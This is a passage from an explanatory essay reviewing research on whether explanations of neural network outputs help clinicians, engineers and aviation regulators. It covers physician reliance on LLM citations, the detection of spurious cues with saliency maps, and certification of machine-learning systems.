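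A citation is another kind of justification, which a doctor can at least read and compare with the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. For each question, the physicians then saw a language model's answer with passages from the medical literature. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

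For safety, the important cases are the 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. When physicians thought none of the passages supported the model, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have been readier to see support, so the citations didn't necessarily cause the change. There was also no group that saw the model's answers without citations.

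The physicians had good reason to rely on the citations. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one passage, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But apparent support still misled the physicians in many of the cases where they should have rejected the model's answer.

Averages can also hide differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing a network's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations, which compared parts of the image with similar training images, reduced it to 14.3 days, a difference that could easily be chance, though the clinicians' confidence rose slightly. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without, and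 nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit.

Reviews of the medical literature give mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affect performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is more positive, reporting better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. However, at least one of the improvements it cites, from 82.5% to 88.5%, is for the AI's advice and explanations combined, so how much the explanations contributed is unknown.

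Explaining a wrong answer has also helped people in some cases. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes people without medical training who interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved them towards the right answer. An explanation can evidently give a reader useful information even if its conclusion is false.

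### Noticing that a network relies on the wrong thing

Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions, so explanations could still help engineers find faults in a network. In one well-known success, the inventors of LIME used it to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people catch errors when they don't know what to look for. They trained networks on images with a planted cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to other images and required the predicted label to switch to the associated class more than 85% of the time. For comparison networks meant not to rely on the cue, the limit on such switches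 was 10%.

Saliency maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but often also when the network didn't. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for hand X-rays with an ideal map that marks only the tag, scoring their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. Four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the network that used the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for the one that didn't. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to researchers who knew about it.

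A cue is also harder to catch when the engineer doesn't already know about it. A saliency map can't highlight the tag if the engineer happens to examine only images without it. Methods that measure a network's reliance on named concepts work only for concepts that somebody has thought to test.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

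| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered people's median rating of the flawed network from 4 to 3, so they became less keen on it but did not clearly reject it. People shown training images also gave sound networks a median of 3, which suggests that the images raised general doubt more than they helped people detect flaws. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed network.

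*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some post hoc explanations may be effective even for unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation on this task. Such a measure can show that explanations of flawed networks differ from those of sound ones. But an engineer usually has one network and no sound version to compare it with, and would still have to notice the difference and recognise it as a fault.

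Explanations therefore seem more useful for following up a suspicion than for raising one. But an engineer who already suspects the tag can test it without an explanation, by adding it to some images and seeing whether the labels change. Adebayo and colleagues did this to establish which of their networks were flawed.

Sufficient reasons have an advantage over saliency maps here because they can avoid the false alarms. As in the skin-tone example, a minimal sufficient reason computed with a complete verifier includes the tag only if the tag can affect the label. *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI* (Falconmore, 2022) uses provably sufficient explanations to debug text classifiers and look for bias. The thesis also describes how to make insufficient explanations from Anchors sufficient by adding as few words as possible. A person still has to judge whether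 a word in the explanation is a legitimate reason.

### Approving a system

Aviation authorities have long approved software without requiring explanations of its outputs. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, describe why a trained network is harder to approve. By their summary, the rules of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require that a system safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. For ordinary software, developers help to show this by tracing every line of code to a written requirement, but they can't do that for a network's weights. They also can't write down every way a runway might look, so they use a large collection of images instead and have to show that it represents the conditions of use.

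Vidot and colleagues did not expect the regulations to change, but they considered the existing technical standards insufficient for showing that a trained network complies. They saw explanations as a possible way to restore some of the confidence lost with traceability, at least for functions with demanding safety levels. A designer looking for faults, an authority assessing the system, an investigator studying an incident, and a pilot who wants a reason before acting each need a different explanation.

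One set of principles for explainable AI has four requirements. A system should give a reason for every output, its audience should be able to understand the reason, the reason should reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should recognise inputs outside its intended use. The bird-classifying network meets the first two. Nothing in its training ensures the third, and it clearly fails the fourth, since it would name a bird species for a photograph of a car and justify the choice.

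Robustness evidence, such as a proof of invariance, deals with noise and sensor malfunctions. According to Vidot and colleagues, it covers only part of what an authority needs to know about the intended function. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) define local robustness more strictly than Huang and colleagues defined safety, because they require the network to give the *correct* label throughout the region. Proofs of robustness take a lot of computing, so Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend them for systems where safety or security is critical and suggest diagnostic methods that take less computing elsewhere. They include explanations among the tools for assurance, but warn that common methods such as LIME lack robustness, and describe sufficient reasons as a remedy. Both surveys treat explanations as a supplement to robustness evidence.

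The case for explanations is stronger in development and incident investigations than in the cockpit or the clinic. An engineer has time, can compare many decisions, and can run the network again to test an idea. For example, when Wu and colleagues' explanations for the taxiing aircraft included an empty area of runway, an engineer could alter that area and measure the effect. An investigator needs to know why a particular decision went wrong, which a network's average accuracy can't reveal. Faithfulness matters much more for this work than for checking a single diagnosis, because a convincing but false explanation would lead the engineer to fix the wrong thing.

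The best-known case against explaining opaque models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. She concludes that developers should build models people can understand directly. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which using such models made no significant difference to people's decisions. Those studies cover only individual decisions, and an engineer can also find a bad rule in a readable model before it causes any error.

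Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues make a different objection in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They doubt that current methods can reassure a doctor about an individual patient, and recommend thorough validation as a more direct route to safety. Validation measures how often the system is right, which is what patients care about, and it doesn't depend on a reader noticing anything. But a network that relies on a hospital's tag will score well on any test images that carry the same tag. An explanation that points an engineer to the tag can show which X-rays are missing from the test.
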